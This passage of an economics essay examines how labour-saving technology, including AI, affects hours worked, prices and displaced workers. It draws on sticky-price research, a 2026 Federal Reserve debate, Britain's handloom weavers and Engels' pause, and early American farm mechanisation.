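| Before | $1,000 | $1.00 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Spending and prices stay put | $1,000 | $1.00 | 1,000 | 90.9 |
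| Price falls 5 per cent | $1,000 | $0.95 | 1,053 | 95.7 |
| Price falls by the whole saving | $1,000 | $0.91 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Price stays put, spending rises 10 per cent | $1,100 | $1.00 | 1,100 | 100 |

If customers spend the same amount at the same prices, they buy the same number of items, and firms need about 9 per cent fewer hours of work. Hours recover if prices fall or people spend more. Prices are slow to fall, but a central bank can speed up the recovery by cutting interest rates, which encourages people and firms to borrow and spend.

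### Hours of work after technology improves

Researchers can't observe technology directly, and output per hour also rises when staff work harder. In *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999), Galí separated better technology from harder work by assuming that only better technology can raise output per hour permanently. He found that hours worked fell persistently after technology improved, in the United States and in most of the other G7 economies. In *Technology Shocks and Aggregate Fluctuations* (2005), Galí and Rabanal updated the American estimates to 2002 and found that hours took more than a year to recover.

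In *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, a 2004 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006, Basu, Fernald and Kimball measured technology differently. They took the growth in output of 29 American industries between 1949 and 1996 and subtracted the part that extra labour, equipment and materials could explain. They also adjusted for effort, using hours per worker as a guide, because a firm that needs more from its staff tends to make them work both longer and harder. The table shows the cumulative changes they estimated after a 1 per cent improvement in technology.

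| Change since before the improvement, per cent | Same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | −0.60 | −0.05 | +0.46 |
| People employed | −0.52 | −0.16 | +0.32 |
| Output | 0.00 | +1.17 | +1.69 |
| Business investment | −1.07 | −0.03 | +1.60 |

Output didn't change in the first year, so firms needed fewer hours of work, as in the second row of the example. Firms also invested less, which counts against the idea that they turn the extra profit from new technology into new jobs within that year.

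Prices fell by about half of the improvement at first and by about 1 per cent in all. Pay in dollars stayed flat, so workers who kept their jobs gained mainly through lower prices. If the estimate for hours applied to all 164 million Americans now in work, a 1 per cent improvement would temporarily remove the equivalent of about a million jobs. Total hours were almost back to normal a year later, but the people who lost their jobs may not have been those who found new work. Pennsylvania's laid-off workers had still not recovered five years later.

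Basu and colleagues think sticky prices are the most likely explanation. They cite a study of Italian firms by Marchetti and Nucci, who found that better technology reduced the use of labour and other inputs only at firms with sticky prices. Other explanations are possible, such as the time it takes to learn a new technology.

The central bank's response may matter too. In the first year after technology improved, hours fell by 0.62 per cent in the period up to 1979 and by 0.29 per cent from 1980. The Fed's inflation-adjusted interest rate fell when technology improved in the later period, but not in the earlier one. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two periods differed, but the pattern fits the Fed having learned to cushion the effect.

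### The dispute over the evidence

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson (2003), in *What Happens After a Technology Shock?*, used Galí's method and got the opposite result. In their estimates, hours per person rose by 0.34 per cent immediately and then kept rising for a while.

The difference comes from whether statisticians study the level of hours per person or the change from one quarter to the next. They should use levels if hours tend to return to a long-run average, and changes if hours wander with no fixed average. Using levels gives a rise in hours after technology improves, while using changes gives a fall. Standard tests can't settle which is right.

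Christiano and colleagues therefore simulated both cases. If levels were the right choice, a researcher who used changes would wrongly find a fall in hours of about the size that other economists had reported. If changes were the right choice, a researcher who used levels would also find a fall on average, not the rise that Christiano and colleagues found. They put the odds at about two to one in favour of levels, and much higher after adding a further test. In a companion paper, *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock* (2003), Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson also found that hours rose when they used an earlier version of the technology measure that Basu and colleagues built.

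Later work weakens their case. Galí and Rabanal also tried levels and found a rise in hours per person too small to distinguish from zero. Total hours and the number of people employed fell with both levels and changes. *Measures of Per Capita Hours and Their Implications for the Technology-Hours Debate* adjusts hours per person for changes in schooling, ageing and government employment, and finds a short-run fall with both methods.

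A temporary fall therefore seems more likely than not, though its size is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that hours might have risen because the central bank offset the effects of sticky prices, so their result doesn't imply that sticky prices are harmless.

These studies cover every kind of technical improvement, including new methods that save materials or make equipment more productive. Automation aimed at replacing workers could reduce hours worked by more than they find. Past improvements have been a minor cause of booms and slumps in employment, and Galí and Rabanal attribute about 5 per cent of the cyclical variation in American hours worked to technology.

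### When laid-off workers are also customers

The sticky-price example assumes that total spending stays the same, but layoffs can reduce it. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model an industry that sells partly to its own workers. Suppose a worker earns 100 and AI can do her job for 30, so her employer saves 70 by replacing her. She recovers 30 of her lost pay through other work or benefits. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so her permanent loss of 70 reduces the industry's sales by 35.

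If seven equal firms share the market, her employer loses only 5 of those sales and the other six lose 30. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate more jobs than would be best for the firms as a group:

share of jobs each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would maximise joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k

Here, s is the saving per job, ℓ is the lost sales per job, N is the number of firms, and k is how quickly jobs get harder to automate. The table uses s = 70, ℓ = 35 and k = 100, so the cost of fitting AI into the firm's work rises steadily from nothing for the first job to 100 for the last.

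| Firms in the industry | Jobs automated, per cent | Change in profit per original job | Workers' income (100 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | +6.1 | 76 |
| 2 | 53 | +4.6 | 63 |
| 7 | 65 | +1.6 | 55 |
| Very many | 70 | 0 | 51 |

In this model, a firm with no competitors bears the whole loss of sales caused by its layoffs, so it stops automating at the level that is best for the industry. With very many firms, competition wipes out the gain in profit and halves workers' income. A firm that refuses to automate still loses sales when its rivals lay off workers. Competition leads to more layoffs, whereas Jean-Baptiste Say expected it to help displaced workers by forcing prices down.

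The result depends on strong assumptions. The model has one industry, one period, fixed wages and identical firms. Workers who keep their jobs spend as much as before, but in the main version owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also show that the problem disappears if the share of profits that owners spend in the industry is at least ℓ/s, or half in this example. If dismissed workers recovered no income and had spent all their pay in the industry, ℓ would be 100, and owners could not replace the lost sales even by spending all $70 they saved.

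The model may overstate the harm for two further reasons. Output is fixed in the main version, so lost spending lowers the price. People who still have money can then buy more with it, but the model's measure of harm includes only wages and profits. The model also has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending weakens.

It also leaves out where the rest of the money goes. Suppose the dismissed worker cuts her spending by 65, and the AI supplier spends the whole 30 it receives on chips, electricity and staff. If the firm's owners keep the 70 it saves, they must spend half of it to keep total spending steady. If competition forces the firm to pass on 40 of the 70, and customers spend nine-tenths of what they save, total spending holds up even if the owners spend nothing. Slow price cuts therefore delay cheaper goods and also slow the creation of new jobs, because the savings stay longer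 with owners, who tend to spend less of any extra income than workers do.

Demand has a similar effect in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a simulation in which AI systems compete with people for vacancies. AI applicants need no time to search, so they win many openings and displace people even when they cost as much as a human worker. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points if customers respond little to lower prices and by almost nothing if they respond strongly. In the main simulation, human employment drops sharply when AI arrives, then recovers about half the loss and stays below the level it would have reached without AI.

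The clearest sign of a layoff trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs in industries with many competing firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to cause this, and AI investment is currently adding to total spending.

### What an inflation target does to cheaper goods

Central banks that replace lost spending usually have to keep inflation near a target, such as the Fed's 2 per cent. Suppose automated goods are 30 per cent of the average basket and get 5 per cent cheaper every year. If x is the yearly rise in all other prices, the central bank hits its target when

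0.30 × (−5) + 0.70 × x = 2

so x must be 5. After ten years, automated goods would be about 40 per cent cheaper, everything else would be about 63 per cent more expensive, and the whole basket would cost about 22 per cent more. Consumer prices as a whole never fall while the central bank hits its target, however much automation saves. The gains have to arrive as higher incomes in dollars.

The alternative is to hold pay and other prices steady and let the prices of automated goods fall by about 10 per cent a year. These goods would get cheaper relative to everything else at about the same pace either way, but the gains would reach people differently.

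| Yearly change, per cent | 2 per cent target | Pay and other prices steady |
|---|---|---|
| Automated goods | −5 | −10 |
| Everything else | +5 | 0 |
| Average basket | +2 | −3 |
| Pay that keeps up with other prices | +5 | 0 |
| Purchasing power of that pay | about +3 | about +3 |
| Purchasing power of an income fixed in dollars | about −2 | about +3 |

A worker whose pay keeps up with other prices does equally well in both cases. The difference matters to people with a fixed amount of dollars, such as a dismissed worker living on severance pay or cash savings. After five years, her money would buy about 10 per cent less under the target and about 16 per cent more if prices fell. The gap is slightly narrower for a household that spends only 15 per cent of its budget on automated goods. The price of its basket would rise by 3.5 per cent a year under the target and fall by 1.5 per cent a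 year without it.

An inflation target can still help displaced workers. To keep inflation at 2 per cent while automated goods get cheaper, the central bank has to keep spending strong in the rest of the economy, which creates vacancies. Displaced workers share in the rising pay if they quickly find one of those jobs, but not while they are out of work.

### Falling prices and fixed debts

The economist George Selgin argued in the 1990s that central banks should let prices fall as productivity rises. When costs fall in a few industries, only those industries need to change their prices. If the central bank instead keeps average prices stable or rising, pay and prices everywhere else have to go up, and many of them are slow to change. Falling prices would also share the gains with savers and people on fixed incomes. Selgin distinguished this deflation, or general fall in prices, from deflation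 caused by a collapse in spending. When productivity is the cause, firms sell more goods at lower prices and can still pay their workers and their debts.

His proposal depends on firms cutting their prices promptly. If total spending stays steady but prices are slow to fall, firms need fewer workers, as in the second row of the first example. The evidence that prices make only about half of their adjustment in the first year suggests that employment could fall for a while.

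The American economist Irving Fisher warned in 1933 that falling prices make fixed debts harder to repay. In his account of the Great Depression, borrowers sold assets to pay their debts, which pushed prices down, so each dollar they still owed was worth more goods. Profits fell, firms went bankrupt and workers lost their jobs, which led to more selling. Fisher estimated that Americans had reduced their debts by about 20 per cent by March 1933, yet the remaining debt was worth about 40 per cent more in goods than the original debt had been.

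Fisher and Selgin were describing different situations. If pay stays at $5,000 a month while prices fall, a $1,370 mortgage payment still takes 27 per cent of a household's income. The burden rises when income falls, as it did for many borrowers after 1929 and does for a displaced worker at any time. If her pay drops to $3,000, the same payment takes 46 per cent.

Debt also makes lower prices less useful to her. Suppose she used to spend all of the $3,630 a month she had left after the mortgage, and now has $1,630. Other prices would have to fall by 55 per cent for her to buy what she bought before, compared with 40 per cent if her mortgage payment fell with them. Moderate inflation would help her if her new pay rose with it. At 2 per cent a year, the share of her income going to the mortgage would fall by about a tenth after five years. A displaced worker with a large mortgage may therefore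 be better off with an inflation target, while one living on cash savings may be better off with falling prices.

Falling prices would be most dangerous if AI cut pay across much of the economy. McWilliams (2026), in *The first victim of AI is the economy. Welcome to the 2030s*, predicts an era of mass deflation and asks how people will repay their debts. A central bank would normally respond by cutting interest rates, but it can't cut them far below zero, because people would switch to cash. In October 2026 the Fed's rate was between 3.75 and 4 per cent, so it had some room to cut.

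### The 2026 dispute at the Federal Reserve

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, has argued that AI will help hold inflation down. In a November 2025 newspaper column, he called it "a significant disinflationary force" (Levin 2026, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*). He reasons that if workers produce more per hour, the economy can grow faster without pushing up prices, and the Fed may be able to set lower interest rates.

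Many of his colleagues are more concerned about the inflation that AI is causing now. Levin quotes Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, as saying that AI's effect on prices was clear, though its effect on productivity was still uncertain. Almazora (2026) reports in *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* that by October, officials including the regional Fed presidents Austan Goolsbee and Beth Hammack increasingly regarded the investment boom as a lasting source of inflation.

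Warsh has not denied that the boom can raise prices. At a conference in Bangkok in October, he described the surge in AI spending as a "shock" that was affecting demand before supply, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). He expected AI to create wealth eventually but thought the path there would probably be "very bumpy". The Fed had raised interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point in September, its first increase since 2023, and left them unchanged in October.

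In a speech in San Francisco on 16 November, Fed Chairman Warsh spent more time than before on the dangers of AI, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices. He did not mention inflation, even though many of his colleagues had blamed data-centre building for raising it and had signalled support for further rate increases (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

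The two views are compatible if they describe different years. Fed governor Lisa Cook expects AI to keep pushing prices up in the near term and then to reduce inflation modestly within the next few years, according to *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026). The practical disagreement is about how far the Fed should act now on expected savings. Basu and colleagues point out that central banks have recognised past changes in technology only after a long delay, so the Fed may not know when productivity has improved enough to justify lower rates.

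The Fed could hurt displaced workers by setting interest rates too low or too high. If it keeps rates low because it expects cost savings that then take years to appear, inflation could stay above target and reduce what severance pay and savings can buy. If it raises rates too far to offset the cost of chips and electricity, employers in every industry may hire less, including those that would otherwise hire people displaced by AI. Higher rates take several months to have their full effect, so they could weaken hiring just as layoffs increase.

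Warsh also described a case in which AI investment earns less than investors expect, so share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. Levin points out that a slowdown in AI spending would also free up memory chips and could make computers cheaper. Davis and von Wachter found that workers lose about twice as much in earnings from a mass layoff when unemployment is high, so cheaper computers would do little for someone who lost her job during the slowdown.

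## Britain, 1780 to 1850

In early industrial Britain, no central bank tried to keep people in work, and most workers had neither votes nor unions. Pay and prices therefore adjusted to new machines with little intervention. Cotton weavers who worked at home earned 240 pence (£1) a week in 1806 but only 99 pence in 1820. Cotton cloth became cheaper, but clothing was a small part of weavers' spending. Food was by far the largest part, and it did not become cheaper. Across the economy, real wages hardly grew for decades while output per worker rose. Historians disagree about how large that gap was and who gained from it.

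### Cheap yarn and new work

Spinners twist raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. Machines took over spinning first. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. With Samuel Crompton's mule of 1780, a machine that spun many threads at once, it took 2,000 hours, and by about 1795 it took 300.

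Cheap yarn greatly increased the demand for weavers. The number of handloom weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 184,000 in 1806, and many of the newcomers were former spinners. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but not afterwards. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought this was because growing trade soon absorbed anyone who lost work. Compensation worked here much as Say described it, with the new jobs appearing in weaving, the trade that used the yarn.

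Women in farming villages did much worse. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, notes that women spun wool as well as cotton in cottages all over England, and that the wool industry employed most of the country's women by 1770. When machines replaced hand spinning, farm labourers' families lost the wife's earnings. Allen blames that loss for much of the rural poverty that people at the time put down to high birth rates. Cotton weaving never employed more than about 240,000 people, disproportionately in Lancashire, so it can't have absorbed most of the women who had spun in southern villages.

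Spinning machines created well-paid jobs for handloom weavers. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned 93 per cent more than they would have if their pay had kept its old ratio to a building labourer's. Their high pay also made it worthwhile to replace them sooner with the power loom, which eventually eliminated their jobs. The power loom that William Horrocks developed around 1803 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65, but it could compete because it ran for more hours a day and the women who worked it earned less than handloom weavers. By Allen's calculation, the machine could undercut hand weavers once it reached 33 passes a minute. If weavers had earned their old relative wage, it would have needed about 70, a speed that loom makers did not reach until around 1820.

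### The handloom weavers

Weavers' pay fell long before their jobs disappeared. The table combines the statistician George Wood's estimates of cotton industry employment, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, with Allen's estimates of how much cloth power looms produced.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory workers, spinning and weaving | Total | Cotton cloth from power looms, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
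| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 | 0 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 | 10 |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 196,000 | 423,000 | 55 |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 220,000 | 408,000 | 71 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | 371,000 | 97 |

Between 1806 and 1820, the weavers' weekly pay fell by 59 per cent, while factory workers' pay barely changed, at just over 120 pence. Cheaper goods made up for none of the weavers' loss, because the prices of what working families bought rose by about 10 per cent between the early 1800s and the early or mid 1820s. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income around 1800 would have bought 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat, an average of 281 pounds. By 1818–25 the average was 103 pounds.

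Weekly earnings understate the loss, because weavers worked longer to make up for lower rates. In their best years they reportedly worked four days a week. By the 1830s many people believed weavers worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

A weaving family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833, a drop of 77 per cent. Rent, loom repairs and similar costs fell only from 5¼ shillings to 4¼, so the money left for food, clothing and everything else fell by 83 per cent.

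Cheaper cloth could not have made up for losses of this size. A standard piece of cloth for printing sold for about 300 pence during the weavers' good years. Allen calculates that it would have sold for 245 pence, 18 per cent less, if weavers had earned their old relative wage, which was about half what they earned in those years. Clothing of all kinds took about 8 per cent of a working family's budget, so an 18 per cent fall in all clothing prices would have cut the family's costs by only 1.5 per cent, and even free clothing would have cut them by only 8 per cent.

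The power loom can't explain most of the early fall in pay, because it produced only a tenth of cotton cloth in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson link the two, and cheaper machine-made cloth can push down prices before it takes much of the market. But another 56,000 people became handloom weavers between 1806 and 1820, because the trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and the added competition for work must have lowered pay too. The power loom probably hurt weavers most later. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a hand weaver. Weavers' pay had fallen to 75 pence by 1830, the same as in 1770, and the number of weavers fell by more than four-fifths over the next twenty years.

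The manufacturers who employed weavers cut pay before jobs, whereas American employers today usually cut jobs first. The manufacturers paid by the piece, so they could offer less for the next piece without dismissing anyone. Freelancers who lose work to AI are in a similar position to the weavers.

### Why the weavers stayed

Some historians thought the weavers were stubborn. David Landes wrote of men who would not give up their independence for better-paid factory work, and E. P. Thompson described entering a mill as a fall in status from a self-motivated man to a "hand". Weaving at home also employed the whole family, who could eat and work together when they chose.

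A lack of other work seems to have mattered more. In 1820 factories employed about 11,000 people in weaving, one for every 22 handloom weavers, and their owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Until 1815, a weaver who moved to a factory would have taken a pay cut. Other trades offered little more. A Northumberland coal miner earned about as much a day in 1822 as in 1800, and farms had little room for more workers. Factory owners also agreed not to hire people who had left other mills in the area.

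When factories expanded, handloom weavers left the trade quickly. Their number fell from 227,000 in 1832 to 53,000 in 1847, though some of that decline must reflect deaths and a lack of recruits. Factories added 135,000 jobs between 1832 and 1850 while handloom weaving lost 187,000, so total employment in cotton fell by 12 per cent. Employment was above its 1832 level again by 1862, but few of the men who lost their trade in the 1830s can have benefited.

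### Engels' pause

Weavers were a small part of the workforce, but wages in other occupations were also growing slowly. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names the period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

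Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. Industry needed machines and mills, and the growing towns needed houses and streets. Employers could not easily use more workers instead. Allen estimates that a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital led them to use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker. New technology therefore raised the demand for capital much faster than owners could supply it, and the return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth.

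Capital grew slowly because workers could not save and owners saved only part of their income. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20 per cent of their profits and landowners about 14 per cent of their rents. Given his figures for each group's share of national income, their combined savings would have been about 7.5 per cent of national income in 1780 and 9.3 per cent in 1840. By the middle of the nineteenth century, they had built up enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. In Ricardo's account, workers also had to wait for owners to save, but in Allen's the savings came from a rise in profits that held wages down in the meantime.

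Allen tested the explanation by simulating the economy with one cause removed at a time. If productivity had kept growing at its pre-industrial rate, neither output nor inequality would have risen. If the population had not grown, real wages would have risen nearly in line with output, because owners would not have had to equip and house so many more people. But population growth can't be the whole explanation, because it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising.

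The model reproduces the timing of the pause well, even though Allen did not build that timing in. However, he set the model to match his own estimates of how national income was divided in 1770 and 1860, so its explanation for the fall in the workers' share is only as reliable as the evidence that the share fell.

### Crafts's reply

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, uses estimates of national output and its prices that were not available to Allen to argue that the workers' share of national income hardly changed. In the working-paper version, Crafts (2020) also corrects Allen's comparison of output per worker with real wages. By Allen's method, output per worker rose by 39 per cent, not 46, and with Allen's price index real wages rose by 18 per cent, not 12.

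The table gives Crafts's figures, with 1770 as 100. He measures the product wage against the prices of everything Britain produced.

| Year | Output per worker | Product wage | Consumption wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 104 | 97 | 105 |
| 1800 | 114 | 104 | 109 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 124 | 114 |
| 1840 | 144 | 140 | 127 |
| 1850 | 154 | 165 | 149 |
| Change, 1780–1840 | +38 per cent | +44 per cent | +21 per cent |

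The product wage kept up with output per worker, so employers as a group were not keeping a growing share of what workers made. Profits took a larger share of national income, but at the expense of landowners. The share going to rent fell from 21 per cent in 1780 to 12.5 per cent in 1840, while labour's share rose slightly, from 57 to 59 per cent.

Workers' living standards lagged because they did not buy most of the goods that became cheaper. Cotton made up 42 per cent of British exports by 1814–16, and its price was falling rapidly. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44 per cent, so Britain had to sell far more cloth to buy the same quantity of imports. Much of the saving from textile machines therefore went to customers abroad.

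Allen had anticipated part of this objection by calculating that labour's share also fell when measured in the prices of the day, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But Crafts points out that Allen's later work, based on contemporary tables of families and their incomes, puts the share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Most other estimates also show a stable or rising share, so Crafts's position is better supported. He and Allen still agree that the consumption wage, which is what mattered to workers, grew much more slowly than output.

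Crafts also thinks there were few productivity gains to share before 1830. Output per worker grew by only 0.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, because most of the economy, including farming, had hardly changed. Steam engines contributed about 0.02 percentage points of that annual growth. He concludes that the period is a poor precedent for the fear that AI will raise productivity quickly while workers' share of income collapses.

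### The dispute over price indices

The size of the pause depends heavily on which estimate of real wages is right. The table compares four estimates for 1780 to 1840, when output per worker rose by about 38 per cent.

| Estimate | Rise in the consumption wage, per cent |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12 |
| Robert Allen | 18 |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35 |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5 |

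If Clark is right, real wages grew faster than output per worker, and there was no pause over the period as a whole. Feinstein and Clark broadly agree about money wages but disagree about prices, mostly after 1815. From 1815 to 1851, real wages rose by 21 per cent on Feinstein's figures, 25 per cent on Allen's and 51 per cent on Clark's.

Much of the disagreement is about bread. Feinstein put bread and flour at about 30 per cent of a working family's budget. Clark originally put them at 18.5 per cent, partly because he included a very low estimate from a political pamphlet of 1734. He later raised the figure to about 30 per cent, but he and Allen still measure the price of bread differently. Clark works it out from the price of wheat, because he suspects that the quality of the bread people bought had declined. Allen uses the recorded price of a standard loaf, whose quality the law defined.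 He argues that bread became cheaper relative to wheat for other reasons, such as better milling and more competition among bakers.

Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index because Clark has no direct evidence that bread got worse. It also uses the best parts of both rivals' work, including Clark's evidence on rents. Even with Clark's prices, economy-wide real wages barely rose until well into the 1810s, and the weavers' losses are large on any index.

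Most income estimates multiply a day's wage by a guess at how many days people worked. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) instead uses payments to workers hired by the year, and concludes that the usual method understates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. If people earned more by working more days, however, their hourly pay may have grown less than their income. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either Humphries and Weisdorf's wage figures or Clark's. The consumption wage probably lagged behind output, but the gap may have been much smaller than the famous comparison of 46 per cent with 12 suggests.

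### Food prices and the Corn Laws

Food and drink made up nearly three-quarters of a working family's budget in Allen's index, so their prices mattered far more than the price of clothing. A one-fifth fall in the price of bread and flour would have cut the cost of the whole basket by nearly 6 per cent. Clothing prices would have had to fall by about 70 per cent to have the same effect.

Bad harvests and the wars with France, which ended in 1815, made food expensive in the early nineteenth century. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports from 1815, helped keep it expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Some historians blame these events for the pause. Allen considers them incidental because his model reproduces the slow wage growth without them. His argument is weaker if Crafts is right that the gap came from the prices of what workers bought.

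Repeal of the Corn Laws does not seem to have ended the pause in wage growth by itself. Between 1840 and 1850 the consumption wage rose by 17 per cent and the product wage by 18 per cent. If cheaper food had been the main cause, the consumption wage should have grown faster than the product wage. Crafts's figures are five-year averages, so they could hide a smaller effect.

Threshing machines took away the winter earnings of many farm labourers, who destroyed the machines in the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32. Like the weavers, these labourers lost income without necessarily getting cheaper food, because food prices depended largely on harvests and import rules.

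### What ended the pause

In Crafts's figures, the consumption wage grew by 0.15 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 1.0 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860. Growth in output per worker tripled at about the same time, to 0.9 per cent a year. Crafts attributes this faster productivity growth to many small improvements that made the famous inventions more useful, though steam power had its largest effect only after 1850. Faster productivity growth gave employers more money to raise pay, and it explains the timing of the wage increase better than anything else does.

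Allen's shortage of capital may also have eased around then, but that explanation is weaker if profits did not rise at workers' expense. Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise new kinds of work, starting with the railways in the 1830s, and the growing power of unions and working-class voters. New work does seem to have grown early, as the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 per cent in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. Votes and unions could have helped to sustain the recovery but came too late to start it, since Acemoglu and Johnson date the growth of real wages from the mid or late 1830s and the broader sharing of prosperity from about 1850.

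### War, population and power

Britain's population grew by 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13 per cent a year over the next fifty years. Before industrialisation, growth that fast would have lowered real wages, because more people had to live off the same land. Crafts calculates that the fall would have been about 25 per cent. In *Considering the Counterfactual*, Crafts and Mills (2022) estimate that the population could grow by 0.4 per cent a year without lowering real wages before 1760, and by 1.5 per cent afterwards. They conclude that rapid population growth was largely responsible for the very slow growth of wages.

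The average worker's real wages stood still during the lag, but these estimates suggest they may have been much higher than they would have been without the new industries. That would have been little comfort to a weaver who had lost three-fifths of his pay. The wage figures also do not separate the effects of machines from those of the wars, which raised prices and disrupted trade for most of the years from 1793 to 1815.

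Workers also had little power to demand a share of the gains. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together while the authorities ignored agreements among employers. Weavers petitioned Parliament for help with little result. In August 1819, after two years of growing protests over weavers' pay, troops attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people who had gathered in Manchester to call for political reform, an attack known as the Peterloo Massacre.

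But weavers had no more power in the 1790s, when manufacturers competed for them and paid them very well. Because weavers had no votes or unions, their pay depended almost entirely on how many other people could do the work and how much cloth manufacturers wanted. Unions might have slowed the fall in piece rates, but they could not have made hand weaving competitive with a machine that produced many times as much cloth. State help might have done more to improve weavers' lives while they waited for other work, but Britain's experience is not enough to judge how much.

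## American cases since 1920

American census takers recorded names, so economists can look for the same person ten or twenty years after a machine took over her work. Historians can't trace individual handloom weavers this way, though they know how many there were and roughly what they earned. Prices are also better documented in the American cases. Cheaper goods did not clearly make up for displaced workers' losses in any of the four cases below, and in one the price rose.

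| Case | Who lost income, and when | Which prices fell, and when | How long the gap lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machines | Adult farm workers in the 1920s and 1930s; cotton pickers, 1949–64 | Food relative to income, lastingly only after 1947 | Two decades or more for the first group |
| Dial telephones | Serving operators, city by city, 1920–40 | None at the switch; phone rates usually rose | At least ten years for serving operators; none for younger women |
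| The 1930s | The unemployed, from 1929 | Farm goods by 1933; many factory goods hardly at all | About twelve years |
| Chinese imports | Factory workers and their towns, from about 2000 | Goods that competed with imports, in the 2000s | None for most shoppers; until at least 2019 in the worst-hit places |

### Tractors, cotton pickers and the price of food

Optimists about AI often point to farming. Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz (2024), in *Why AI will not lead to a world without work*, note that in the late nineteenth century nearly half of Americans worked on farms, and food took over 40 per cent of disposable income. Now about 1 per cent work on farms, and food takes about 12 per cent. They credit cheaper food with creating the jobs that replaced farm work.

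This is true over 150 years, but the delay within that period was long. The table combines farm employment figures from the USDA Economic Research Service's *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* with figures from the Census Bureau's *Food Consumption Per Capita and Food Expenditures*.

| Year | Share of workers in farming, per cent | Food as a share of disposable income, per cent |
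|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| 1945 | 16 | 19.5 |
| 1970 | 4 | 13.8 |
| 2000 | 1.9 | 10.1 |

The figure for 1945 is misleading because the government was rationing food and controlling its price. Food took 23.9 per cent of income in 1929 and 23.8 per cent in 1947, so families got no lasting relief for 18 years. The share fell by 10 points over the next 23 years.

The share of income spent on food is only a rough guide to food prices, because it also falls when incomes rise. The USDA Economic Research Service attributes its decline since the mid-1940s to both cheaper food and higher incomes. The share can also rise while prices fall. In 1933 food took 25.9 per cent of income, the highest figure in the series, although farm prices had collapsed.

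Ford began mass-producing tractors in 1917, and American farms had about a million by 1930. Olmstead and Rhode calculated in *Reshaping the Landscape* that by 1944 tractors were saving 1.7 billion hours of work a year compared with 1917–21, about 8 per cent of all farm labour. That is equivalent to 850,000 workers at 2,000 hours a year each, or a million at 1,700 hours, which was more typical of farm work.

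Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, traced Midwestern men from the 1910 census to those of 1930 and 1940. Early tractors worked well for wheat, oats and hay but badly for corn, so she used the crops each county grew in 1910 to predict where farmers would buy tractors. Among men who already worked in farming in 1910, each extra tractor per 100 acres lowered the chance of having a job in 1930 by about 16 percentage points, compared with other workers in the same county. Most of the displaced men left the labour force. The country had about a tenth of a tractor per 100 acres in 1930, which implies a fall of about 1.6 points. By 1940 the effect was a quarter as large.

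Where tractors spread, farm boys who were under 18 in 1910 were more likely to be farming as adults and less likely to have moved away by 1940, the opposite of what the usual account predicts. They had less schooling and lower wages than they would otherwise have had, but more income from other sources, which for a farmer can include the farm's profits. Eisner's results are only suggestive, because she found some of the same patterns between 1900 and 1910, before the tractors came.

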